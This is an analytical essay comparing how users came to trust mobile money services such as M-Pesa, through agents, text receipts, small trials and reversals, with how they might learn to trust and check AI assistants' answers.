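In a trial with small businesses in Kenya, nobody stood between the user and the AI assistant. Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited hundreds of owners and gave a random half of them a WhatsApp contact. The contact connected them to GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Owners asked questions, read the answers and decided what to do.

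On average, access to the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%, according to *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to carry out different pieces of it.

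This explanation is less certain than the result. In an earlier version of the paper, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems. If the current explanation is right, the weaker owners needed help with choosing, which more advice couldn't provide. A mentor with a successful owner's judgement might have provided that help, but one whose judgement was no better than the weaker owner's would have added little except encouragement.

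GPT-4 is an old model, and a better one would presumably give fewer bad suggestions to choose from. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), a more recent trial, had some students practise with an AI tool called Vantage before writing a business plan. The 36 who practised scored 67.6% on average, compared with 60.5% for the 16 who didn't, a barely statistically significant difference. The participants were students writing plans, so the trial can't show whether a newer assistant would still hurt struggling firms.

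Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, tried to make this choice easier. At workshops in Maryland, in the United States, 14 people checked business plans that an AI tool had written for them. The tool linked each claim to what the entrepreneur had typed, and participants discussed the plans in pairs and then as a group. This should help owners spot a wrong price or an invented product, because they know the truth about both, but they still can't know whether the plan will make money.

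### How the job differs from a shop agent's

A support agent in Malawi does very different work from an early M-Pesa agent, but both are local people, trained by a company, who give their neighbours access to a service they couldn't easily use alone.

| | Shop agent | Intermediary for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What they pass on | Cash and electronic money, which the customer can count | An answer that neither person may be able to judge |
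| When an error shows | Usually within minutes, in a text message or a balance | At harvest, after months of illness, or never |
| Typical fault | Charging too much | Passing on a wrong answer, or blocking or garbling a right one |
| What they risk | Commission, customers and the contract | Often little, because few people trace the harm to the answer |
| What an inspector can check | Price poster, float and logbook | The conversation, if the inspector knows the subject |

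Overcharging is mostly a problem of honesty, and posted prices can help with it. But an honest support agent can pass on a wrong dose of pesticide without knowing it, and better pay or the threat of dismissal won't help her recognise the mistake.

The person placed between users and an assistant may well know less than the assistant. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a Rwandan study in which language models outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points out of 5 on written cases. This result is a good reason to use the models, but it doesn't support relying on clinicians to catch the models' remaining errors.

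Users may also favor an intermediary who serves them worse. At Penda, 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who had received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. Medical care is a credence good, meaning that patients often can't judge its quality even after receiving it, so a clinical officer who refuses needless antibiotics may lose patients.

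### Error rates, complaints and rivals

In Ghana, posted prices, a complaints number and new competitors all made shop agents more honest. Deployers of AI assistants have tried parts of the first two, and the results show why these measures are hard to copy.

An error rate is the closest equivalent to mobile money's posted prices, but it depends heavily on who does the grading. Penda's own staff audited 100 consultations with the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. The outside panel later found harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations. At that rate, the audit would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none, so the two groups must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of advice. In Kano, over a third of recommendations were wrong when judged against those of a doctor who had examined the patient.

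Farm advice has the same problem. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, recommends benchmarks, which score assistants on a standard set of questions. A benchmark would help a charity choose between two assistants, but a support agent couldn't use it to check whether a particular answer about cassava is right.

Separate error rates for different kinds of question would be more useful to an intermediary than a single average, because they are specific enough to act on. A notice in the Kano clinics could have shown health workers that the model's suggested changes to laboratory tests moved the tests away from the doctor's plan 53% of the time, compared with 25% for changes to patient advice. The study didn't test such a notice, which would need updating with each new model.

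Complaint systems catch very little. Any member of Penda's staff can file a patient safety report, but they filed only 12 during the ten weeks of Korom and colleagues' study. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of the study visits they rated. The reports were still useful. They covered two deaths that the alerts might have helped prevent, including that of a patient whose officer had no access to the tool, and none attributed harm to the tool's advice.

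In Kano, health workers could report an error by the model after each patient, but they had to write an explanation. They reported errors in 0.5% of visits. When they left the study and only had to tick a box, 10 of 18 agreed that the model had made errors. A complaint line for an AI assistant should therefore take one tap, and a qualified person should check a random sample of the answers nobody complained about.

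Most users lack a rival source of advice. Only 13% of Malawian farmers regularly get expert guidance, according to a 2023 report cited by iAfrica. A second assistant from another provider would be cheap, though it can't settle an argument the way a second shop's price can. Suppose each assistant is right on 90 questions out of 100 and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 81 questions, only one will be right on 18, and both will be wrong on 1. If the support agent sends every disagreement to a human expert, at most one wrong answer in 100 gets through, and the expert reviews only 18 or 19 questions. If the two assistants always make the same mistakes, all 10 wrong answers get through unnoticed. Real assistants probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and none of these deployments seems to have tried using a second one.

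### When an intermediary corrects trust

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Farmers who use it alone act on half its answers, whether right or wrong. When a support agent they like reads the answers aloud, they act on 80% of them.

| | Right answers acted on | Wrong answers acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers alone | 40 | 10 |
| Support agent passes everything on | 64 | 16 |
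| Support agent stops 10 wrong answers and 5 right ones | 60 | 8 |

The agent who passes everything on has inflated trust, since farmers now accept more of the assistant's answers, both right and wrong. Farmers still benefit from acting on more answers if a wrong one does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good. If it does more harm than that, they would be better off without the assistant, and the agent makes things worse by being persuasive. In either case, the agent who filters leaves farmers better off than if they used the assistant alone, and she doesn't have to be especially good at filtering.

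The health workers in Kano behaved much like the agent who passes everything on. They followed fewer recommendations, but followed good and bad ones at nearly the same rate. When they knew the subject, though, they were quite good at filtering out bad recommendations. So an intermediary is likely to correct users' trust on matters she could partly answer herself, and to inflate it on matters where she knows as little as they do.

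Someone who sounds trustworthy still needs this knowledge. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) found that people without medical training preferred Nigerian health workers' answers when the workers had used ChatGPT-3.5, especially for trustworthiness. The aided answers were also more accurate, according to the study, so this preference was reasonable on average. But these reviewers had no good way to check the medical content, and they might have liked a well-written wrong answer just as much.

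It also matters whether the person or the tool answers first. At Penda the officer decides first and the tool looks for mistakes, so a wrong plan goes unchallenged only if both miss the problem. With Ulangizi the app answers first and the support agent has to find any fault, which is harder for someone with no answer of her own. Support agents who know the crop could write down their own advice before seeing the app's reply, and send the question to an expert if the two differ. Those who don't know the crop can at least tell the farmer that the answer comes from the app and that they can't vouch for it.

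The operator of such a service can test the support agent and the assistant together, much as the undercover customers tested shop agents in Ghana. A tester posing as a farmer asks questions that a local agronomist can answer, and the app gives deliberately wrong answers to some of them. The operator then counts how many of those errors reach the tester uncorrected.

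## Giving users small trials and receipts they can check

Early M-Pesa customers could check for themselves whether a transfer worked by depositing a small sum, sending it to a relative and phoning to ask whether it had arrived.

### A first deposit of $1.25

Safaricom made this test cheap. Mas and Radcliffe describe how a shop agent took the customer's details from an identity document, and Safaricom texted her a four-digit start key that she used to activate the account and choose a PIN. Registration and deposits were free, and the account had no minimum balance. The smallest deposit was about $1.25, so that was the most she could lose on a first try. Testing a withdrawal as well cost about 33 cents in fees.

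Some people first used M-Pesa to collect money that someone else had sent them. Customers could send money to anyone in Kenya with a mobile phone. A recipient without an account got a code by text message and exchanged it for cash at an M-Pesa shop. The recipient paid nothing, and the sender paid roughly triple the usual fee. Safaricom hoped that senders would press their relatives to register, and that the relatives would want to after such an easy start.

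No transaction could exceed $500. The cap was meant to hinder money laundering, but it also limited how much a customer could lose through one mistake.

A small trial is poor protection against a swindler, who may promptly repay $1.25 to attract $500. Small trials were more useful with M-Pesa because the same software handled small and large sums in the same way. Customers could learn less from them about withdrawals, since a shop agent with $1.25 in his till might not have $300.

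### When the text message was late

After each transaction, Safaricom texted the customer her new balance. For a transfer, the text also gave the amount and the recipient's name and number, so the sender could see at once if she had made the most common mistake, paying the wrong person. Showing the name before payment catches this mistake sooner. The shop also kept a signed logbook as a second record.

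Safaricom's computers, not the shop agent, sent the confirmation text. If the agent pocketed a customer's cash without crediting her account, Safaricom sent no text. A genuine text was therefore good evidence that he had credited the account, though a missing one was much harder to interpret.

Suppose one deposit in 1,000 fails. On a quiet day, the text is also late for one successful deposit in 1,000, so about half of the customers still waiting for a text have a real problem. On a busy day, the network delays 100 texts in 1,000, and only about one waiting customer in 100 has a real problem. But the customer can't see how busy the network is. She knows that she has handed over cash and that the text, which usually comes within a minute, hasn't arrived. The man in Kibera who came back the next day to demand his "stolen" money was in this position. A notice in the shop that texts were running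 late might have spared the agent the accusation.

Customers could also request their balance from the M-Pesa menu. Safaricom at first charged so little for this that the number of requests became a burden. It then raised the price, and requests fell substantially. By 2010 a balance check cost 1.3 cents. The requests may have made late texts more common, because both travelled over the same network, and a customer whose text was late had good reason to check their balance.

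The higher price presumably deterred idle balance checks more than checks by worried users, but it was hardest on people with small balances. For someone with $2.70 in her account, 1.3 cents is about 0.5% of her balance.

### Debit cards in Mexico

The best evidence that checking builds trust comes from a bank rather than mobile money. *How Debit Cards Enable the Poor to Save More* (Bachas, Gertler and colleagues, 2017) studied urban families in Oportunidades, a Mexican programme that pays poor families who send their children to school and take them for health check-ups. The government paid the benefits into accounts at Bansefi, a state bank. The accounts had no monthly fee and no minimum balance, but few people saved in them. About 90% of clients made one withdrawal every two months, taking out 99.5% of the benefit on average.

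From 2009 the government gave these families debit cards, in some places earlier than in others, so Bachas and colleagues could compare people who already had a card with similar people still waiting for one. They used five years of records from nearly 350,000 accounts at 359 branches.

The card let people withdraw cash and check their balance at any bank's cash machine. The nearest machine was typically 1.3 km away, compared with 4.8 km for a Bansefi branch. Withdrawals rose by 40% immediately. The share of people who kept savings in the account rose more slowly, from 13% to 87% over two years. By then, people with cards had built up savings equal to 2% of their annual income. That is more than most other ways of encouraging saving have achieved, including higher interest rates and financial education.

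Only 16% of people began saving as soon as they got the card, so convenience alone doesn't explain why they saved. Most left small sums in the account at first and checked the balance often, then checked less as they saved more. Bachas and colleagues found this pattern within individual accounts, and it became stronger when they excluded checks made on the same day as a withdrawal. The accounts had no overdraft fees, so people weren't checking to avoid them. In a survey, people who had recently received a card were less likely to trust the bank than those who had held one longer.

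At least some of the savings seem to have been new, not moved from other savings. After about a year with the card, families' incomes had not changed, but their spending had fallen by about 4.9% of income. This estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be as low as 1%, so some of the money may have come from other savings.

The cards were introduced in stages, which makes it fairly certain that they caused the saving. It is less certain that checking balances did, because the cards also made withdrawing easier, and no group got one benefit without the other. The study also doesn't show how quickly customers would have noticed a dishonest bank. Still, a customer who checks her balance can see if money is missing, so this kind of trust depends partly on how the bank behaves. Mobile money customers can check from home, which should help, but they may not worry about a phone company in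 the same way that Mexicans worried about a state bank.

Bachas and colleagues also mention a trial in which a collector visited customers every week to take deposits and printed a receipt with the new balance on the spot. The bank considered the receipts crucial to customers' trust in its collectors.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking pays when it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

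*c* < *pL*

where *c* is the cost of the check, *p* the chance of an error, and *L* the loss if nobody notices the error. This assumes that the check always finds the error in time to put it right. If it finds only a share *q* of errors, the right-hand side becomes *pqL*.

The average M-Pesa deposit or withdrawal was about $33. Checking costs 1.3 cents, so it is worth checking a $33 deposit if the chance of an error is above 0.013 ÷ 33, or about 1 in 2,500. Checking is therefore worth the cost for a customer whose text is missing, because her chance of a problem is about 1 in 100 even on the busy day in the example. If the text has arrived, she would be wasting her money by checking, because the text already contains her balance. For the smallest deposit, $1.25, checking is worth the cost only if the chance of an error is above about 1 in 100.

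A new customer doesn't know the error rate *p*, but she can learn about it by checking. Suppose that at first every rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely to her. After *n* checks without an error, she should put the chance of an error next time at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. If a trip to the cash machine costs her 50 cents in time and fares, and $33 is at stake, she can stop after about 64 good checks. If the trip costs $5, she can stop after about five. (Strictly, she should go on a little longer in both cases, because early checks also inform later decisions.) A sensible customer would therefore check often at first and less often later, as customers did in Mexico. Cheaper checks also let her base her trust on more evidence.

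Medical advice from an AI assistant is much more expensive to check. Suppose a mother asks about her sick child and can check the answer only by going to a clinic, which costs her $6 in fares, fees and lost earnings. If the assistant is wrong on 5% of such questions, the visit is worth making when a wrong answer would do more than $120 of harm ($6 ÷ 0.05). If the clinic's staff catch only half the errors, the threshold rises to $240. She should probably go if the child is struggling to breathe, but not for a mild cough.

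But she has to guess how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm an error would do, whereas the M-Pesa customer knew exactly how much money was at risk. If she went to the clinic to check every answer, the assistant would save her nothing. Checking on a screen is easier, though *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that it still takes attention and often other resources.

### Forged receipts

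Fraudsters have sent Zaad customers text messages that imitate the company's own. A shopkeeper who sees such a text may hand over goods for a payment that nobody has made. The forgery works because genuine texts are so reliable that people stop checking further.

A shopkeeper can guard against forged texts by checking his balance in the menu, which comes from the company's ledger. Zaad charged no fees for this, and it took only a few seconds. He is most likely to skip the check when he is busy or has received hundreds of genuine texts in a row. If a customer checks less as her trust grows, as those in Mexico did, that is sensible when the bank is honest, but it also makes her easier to cheat with a forgery.

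A made-up citation is the nearest equivalent to a forged receipt in an AI assistant's answer, although no one need intend fraud. One interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) had followed an assistant's links to websites that didn't exist. Opening such a link exposes the problem immediately. Discovering that a real page doesn't support the claim takes longer, because someone has to read the page.

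### Links that few people open

A good link resembles M-Pesa's text message because the page behind it usually comes from someone other than the assistant. But assistants have often given no link. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between people and assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Among answers that made a checkable claim and got a relevant reply, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

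The software that detected these appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small audit, so the true share may be nearer 21%. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, and the published records may have lost some links. Answers today probably contain more links. Even so, the gap is very wide, and an answer that mentions an official notice without linking to it sounds verified but gives the user no source to check.

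Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers. This figure includes asking the assistant whether it was sure, which is a weak test because the same assistant replies. It isn't clear from the records whether anyone opened a link or looked elsewhere.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded clicks from only 12 students, who judged the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students used ChatGPT's sources most, but clicked only about 12% of them. Yet they mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The low click rate may make them seem more careless than they were, since ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 sources per answer, and a student who opened just one per answer would have opened about 11%.

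People say they check answers more often than click rates suggest. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. They most often searched online themselves, so a low click rate on sources doesn't prove that nobody checks. But one interviewee said she would probably skip the sources if she was in a rush.

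Links seem to help when people have time to use them. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found in an experiment with 308 people that participants relied less on wrong answers when the assistant provided sources. Providing sources matches people's trust to the assistant's reliability better than most other features researchers have tried.

A provider can also make checking easier by linking to the exact page. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an assistant built on World Bank reports that does this. It also declines to answer some questions and explains why. Users gave both features as reasons for trusting it. One contrasted it with assistants that put a couple of links at the bottom and leave the reader to match them to the text. But these are users' own accounts of why they trusted it, and people can sincerely praise citations they haven't opened.

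### Confidence labels

Some assistants could attach a confidence label to each answer to show users which answers to check. These labels are useful only if answers marked "high" are right more often than the rest. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right and marks 70 of its answers "high", of which 66 are right. A user who accepts only those 70 accepts 66 of the 80 right answers (82.5%) and 4 of the 20 wrong ones (20%), a gap of 62.5 percentage points. If the assistant assigns the 70 "high" labels at random, she accepts about 70% of both the right and the wrong answers, and the gap disappears. She can't tell just by looking at the labels whether they are informative or random.

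Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 Americans a screenshot of one answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times the correct one. Both right and wrong answers appeared with high and low confidence, so the study in effect tested expressions of confidence that were useless for telling them apart.

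On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw some expression of confidence rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. They rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62, so the confidence label affected their ratings as much as whether the answer was right, even though the label contained no information. Both effects were small, and people could not click on anything or search for the answer in the screenshot.

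Once people learned whether the answer was right, the particular indicator they had seen no longer affected their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.42 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. An empty label is therefore most dangerous on credence goods such as medical advice, where people may never learn that the answer was wrong.

People also disagree about what a confidence label means. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found three interpretations of a percentage: the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, and how closely the answer followed its source. One user took high confidence to mean that the assistant had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

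Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues show in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* how much a good confidence label might help. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose an answer, saw a simulated assistant's advice, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and chose again. The advice was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people working alone in an earlier pilot were right only about 26% of the time.

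On 8 of the puzzles, the confidence label matched the advice, high for right advice and low for wrong advice, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On 7 puzzles the label was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points, which could have been chance. The other 5 were labeled medium confidence. On the study's measure of following wrong advice, participants scored 0.46 when the label was misleading and 0.14 when it matched. They were also much more likely to reject right advice labeled low confidence.

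The 20-point gain is probably more than a real label could produce. On the puzzles with matching labels, no wrong answer had a confident label, but even a well-calibrated assistant sometimes gives one to a wrong answer. In the example above, 4 of the 70 answers marked "high" were wrong, and this experiment would have counted those labels as misleading. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with matching labels may have been easier to improve on.

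Participants rated advice with matching labels slightly more useful, at 2.21 out of 4 compared with 2.09. Confidence made a bigger difference, with high-confidence advice rated 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. A provider that went by user ratings would therefore have more reason to make its assistant sound sure than to make its labels accurate. Whoever deploys the assistant should count how often answers marked "high" are right on local questions before showing anyone the labels.

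### Explanations, and answering first

An explanation comes from the same assistant the user is trying to judge, so it doesn't give the user an independent check on the answer. A receipt written by the shop agent would have the same problem. In the experiment that found a benefit from sources, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

Suppose again that an assistant is right on 80 questions out of 100. It produces a convincing explanation for 76 of its right answers and for 18 of its 20 wrong ones. Of those 94 answers, 81% are right, so a convincing explanation gives a user almost no help in judging whether an answer is right. Now suppose that a linked page supports 76 of the right answers but only 2 of the wrong ones. Of those 78 answers, 97% are right. The linked page is better evidence because it rarely supports a wrong answer.

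A programmer can also get receipts from the tools an assistant uses, such as a search or a database. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system that uses these receipts to sort an assistant's claims into levels of trust. Claims marked "fully verified" were right 98.7% of the time, "partial" ones 82.5% and "unreliable" ones 23.4%. For most of the fully verified claims that were wrong, the receipt was valid but the tool had returned wrong data. M-Pesa's text messages had the same limit, since they confirmed what was in the ledger but not what was in the bank.

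Another idea is to make people answer before they see the assistant's answer. Several earlier studies found that this improved decisions or made people less ready to agree with an AI system. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. About 300 people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system gave its prediction either straight away or after the participant had made one, and was wrong about 4 of the 15 students. Half the participants also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the system's prediction.

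People who answered before seeing the prediction accepted more of the wrong predictions than people who saw it straight away. The study's estimate implies that their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high. Explanations had no significant effect on this, but they were associated with higher self-reported trust among people who answered first and slightly lower trust in the other group.

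It is unclear why answering first made things worse, but Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the advice. The result rests on only four wrong predictions, the stakes were imaginary, and participants didn't learn the right answers along the way. It conflicts with the earlier studies, so the effect may depend on the task. The result is another reason for a farm adviser who writes down her own advice first to send disagreements to an expert rather than settle them herself.

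### From easy questions to hard ones

Users could learn about a $500 transfer from a $1.25 trial because the system handled both in the same way. A user can't generalize as safely from one question to another with an AI assistant, and she naturally begins with questions she can check, such as the name of a capital city. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes, for example, that when a model is good at spotting pneumonia on chest scans, people may assume it is good at diagnosis in general.

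Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much trust people carry from one task to another. In their experiment, 240 people used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. For every 10 percentage points higher that people rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they expected 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next. Someone who finished the grammar task believing the assistant was right 90% of the time would therefore start the travel task expecting its accuracy to be 9 to 12 points higher than someone who believed it was right 60% of the time.

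Some carry-over is reasonable, because a model that is better at one thing is often better at others. But as people saw new results, they corrected their beliefs only about half as fast as probability theory calls for. These beliefs were the main influence on whether they accepted the assistant's work.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They varied whether the failures were all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

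The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to do as well as in the demonstration, and cared only about the average payoff, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. People started out cautious but reacted to the extra failures much less than the odds justified. Their bids also reflected confidence in themselves, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool. Whether the failures had been on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. This gives little hope that people will work out an assistant's weak spots from a few examples, though it doesn't show that they ignore difficulty.

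But a pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), suggests that people do become warier when a problem looks hard. On simple problems, 47.8% of participants thought all of an AI system's results were correct, but only 4.5% did on complex ones. The percentages imply only 22 or 23 participants, though, and a medical question can look simple to a patient and still be hard.

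A better assistant can do more harm if people trust it on hard questions because it got easy ones right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) sets out the argument formally. Suppose one assistant fails on both easy and hard questions, so people soon stop using it. Another gets the easy questions right but fails on the hard ones. The second is at least as good on every question, but its users go on to ask it hard questions and act on the wrong answers.

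A trial for new users should include hard questions from their own work and show them where the assistant fails. An assistant that answers all 50 questions in a trial correctly could still get up to about 6% of similar questions wrong, and its error rate on other kinds of questions could be higher. A clinic could also copy M-Pesa's cap by at first letting staff use the assistant only for decisions they can easily check or reverse.

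## Letting users undo mistakes

A new M-Pesa customer with a first deposit of $1.25 could lose little by mistake. Later, one wrong digit in a phone number could send a month's rent to a stranger. Safaricom responded by showing customers whom they were about to pay and by taking back money sent to the wrong person.

### Fifteen seconds to press 1

Until 2015, M-Pesa customers saw only the recipient's number before they paid, and the name appeared afterwards in the confirmation text. Safaricom received an average of 12,000 calls a day from customers who had paid the wrong person. CGAP's *Safaricom Launches Feature to Stop Erroneous Transfers* (2015) cites research in which fear of this mistake was an important reason poorer people had shop agents make payments for them.

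In October 2015 Safaricom was rolling out a name check called Hakikisha, Swahili for "verify". After the customer entered her PIN, the recipient's name appeared on the screen for 15 seconds. She could press 1 to stop the payment; otherwise it went through. This protected only customers who read the name, understood the instruction and reacted in time. M-Pesa's product manager, Anita Kaunga, later acknowledged that many customers didn't know what to do.

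Safaricom then replaced the countdown with a yes-or-no question, and the money now moves only after the customer answers yes. TechCabal's *Safaricom’s big fix* reports that reversal requests have fallen from 12,000 a day to 4,000.

It is hard to say how much of this fall the new question caused. The 12,000 figure matches the daily calls Safaricom reported in 2015, when the first version had just arrived, so the comparison may include the effect of both versions. It may also compare phone calls with requests of every kind, and a worried customer can call several times about one payment.

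Frankline Sunday's *Hakikisha* (2015), a newspaper report on the launch, puts the number of users at 21.7 million, and by November 2024 it had grown to 34 million. If the earlier and later request counts cover the same kind of request, the rate fell from 5.5 to 1.2 a day per 10,000 users, or by almost 80%, a larger drop than Safaricom reports. But in 2022 Safaricom also made reversals harder to get, which would have discouraged requests even if customers were making just as many mistakes. Giving the new question to a random half of customers first would have shown whether it caused the drop.

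Some people used the name check to find out whose number they had, starting payments they never meant to finish. Safaricom now limits such attempts to five a day.

### A text to 456

A customer who notices the mistake after paying can forward the whole confirmation text to 456. Safaricom's *M-PESA Reversal* promises an update within two hours but gives no final deadline for these requests. She can also ask through the company's apps, though only straight after the payment, or phone customer service, which can take up to 72 hours according to Nairobi News' *Safaricom unveils new feature to curb dishonest M-Pesa reversals*.

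Safaricom has to reverse a mistaken transfer before the recipient withdraws the money from a shop agent, because it can move electronic money between accounts but can't retrieve banknotes. In 2015 CGAP wrote that most recipients had withdrawn the money or sent it on by the time the customer got through to the call centre, and the customer then had to go to the police. Betty Mwangi, Safaricom's director of financial services, said that most requests were resolved successfully. Neither gave figures, and "resolved" could include telling a customer that her money had gone.

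### Passengers who took back their fares

M-Pesa reversals used to go through automatically, so some passengers paid their matatu fare and then reversed the payment. Some shoppers did the same to traders. Many matatu crews responded by accepting only cash, so honest passengers could no longer pay them by phone.

Business Today's *Changes to M-Pesa Reversal Procedure Introduced* (2022) reports that Safaricom announced in June 2022 that it would ask recipients before reversing a payment. It holds the money while an automated call asks the recipient to accept or decline the reversal. Safaricom said it would hear both sides if the recipient declined. Businesses can also use accounts that block customers' reversals altogether, according to Doğan, Gilbert and Kotut's *Easy Come, Easy Go* (2025).

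The new rule protected the conductors, but it left anyone who had made an honest mistake dependent on a stranger's goodwill. In June 2026 a customer complained on X that recipients could decline a reversal and that Safaricom then sent people to the police, and asked, "Then what's the point of reversal?" People Daily's *Safaricom explains steps to take when wrong-money recipient declines MPESA reversal requests* (2026) quotes the company's answer, which was to contact the recipient directly or report the matter to the police. Few people will go to the police over $10, and the company didn't mention hearing both sides.

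Telesom's rule for mistaken Zaad transfers favours the sender. According to Stremlau and Osman, staff freeze the money in the recipient's account and tell the recipient to send it back. If the recipient doesn't, staff return it to the sender without the recipient's consent. When both people claim the money, Telesom refers them to the police, a court or their clan elders.

### Who loses under each rule

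Suppose 1,000 people ask to take back payments of $10 each, and the money is still in the recipients' accounts. Of the senders, 800 paid a stranger by mistake, and 200 paid a trader and now want to keep their purchase for free. Of the 800 strangers, 600 agree to return the money, 150 ignore the request and 50 falsely claim they earned it. Of the 200 traders, 180 object and 20 miss the message. Assume that under the consent rule, no answer means no refund.

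| Rule | Honest senders repaid | Honest senders refused | Traders cheated | Disputes passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic (M-Pesa before the 2022 change) | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Recipient's consent (M-Pesa since then) | 600 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeze and return (Zaad) | 750 | 0 | 20 | 230 |

The automatic rule and the consent rule each leave 200 innocent people $10 poorer, but they are different people. The totals match only because of the numbers chosen. If just 50 of the 1,000 requests were fraudulent, the automatic rule would cheat 50 traders, while the consent rule would leave nearly 240 honest senders unpaid. In general, if *f* is the share of requests that are fraudulent and *r* the share of strangers who keep the money, the consent rule does less harm when

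*f* > *r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

With a quarter of strangers keeping the money, the threshold is 20%.

Both shares change over time, though. Automatic reversals attract cheats, so *f* rises, and *r* rises once recipients learn that they can decline without consequences. Safaricom may well have been right to switch in 2022, but it could still face growing complaints from honest senders.

Zaad's rule does best in the table because a stranger who receives money by mistake gains nothing by ignoring the company. To keep the money he has to lie, and an elder or a judge may examine his claim. But the rule still leaves 230 disputes for somebody else to settle, and it requires Telesom to be able to take money out of anyone's account. Customers therefore have to trust Telesom not to take their money on a false report. Stremlau and Osman found no outside limit on this power except the harm that abusing it would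 do to the company's reputation.

None of the three rules can recover money once it has been withdrawn as cash. If half of the 800 strangers had already withdrawn it, 400 honest senders would lose their money under any of the rules, which is more than the largest difference between the rules in the table. The name check therefore probably helps customers more than any improvement to reversals would.

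### Refunds for payments that never arrived

People know that money sometimes reaches the wrong account, and fraudsters take advantage of this. In one scam that Stremlau and Osman describe, a fraudster sends the victim a forged Zaad text and claims to have paid her by accident. Thinking she is returning the payment, she sends the fraudster her own money.

A real reversal couldn't do this damage, because the company would find no payment to reverse. So the best reply to a stranger who asks for money back is to tell him to request a reversal. One person in a survey by Doğan and colleagues gave this answer. The survey collected 89 scams from 73 Kenyans, mostly young, educated smartphone users. Imitations of M-Pesa messages were the most common kind, with 32 cases. Respondents more often protected themselves by checking the sender's number or their own balance.

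Fraudsters also target shop agents with fake reversals. Safaricom's *Fake reversal instructions* warns that they send a customer to the nearest shop agent to complete a supposed reversal, then use the customer's phone to pose as customer care. The Star (2025) describes an agent who gave such a caller his float number and PIN and lost 19,000 shillings (about $150). Another agent lost her entire float of 42,700 shillings to a man who said his withdrawal had gone to the wrong number. The consent rule may have made these calls more believable, since Safaricom does phone people about reversals.

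In February 2026 the central bank let Safaricom hide part of the phone number in payments between individuals, as TechCabal's *How M-Pesa’s new number masking feature could stop thousands of scams* (2026) reports. This should make it harder for fraudsters to collect numbers, but an honest stranger who receives money by mistake needs the sender's permission to see the full number and call back.

### What an AI assistant can take back

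Many AI assistants now answer questions and also take actions, such as editing files, sending messages and spending money. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts such actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Looking up a price |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved copy | Editing a private draft |
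| Compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Cancelling a booking for a small fee |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help, or unlimited effort | Changing who can open an account |
| Irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing a patient's records to a stranger |

An action is restorable only if there is a full record of how things were before, the assistant or its user has the authority to put them back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A mistaken M-Pesa payment is not restorable even when it has just been sent, because someone else already has the money. The consent rule makes the money hard to recover, and the payment becomes practically irreversible when the recipient withdraws the cash.

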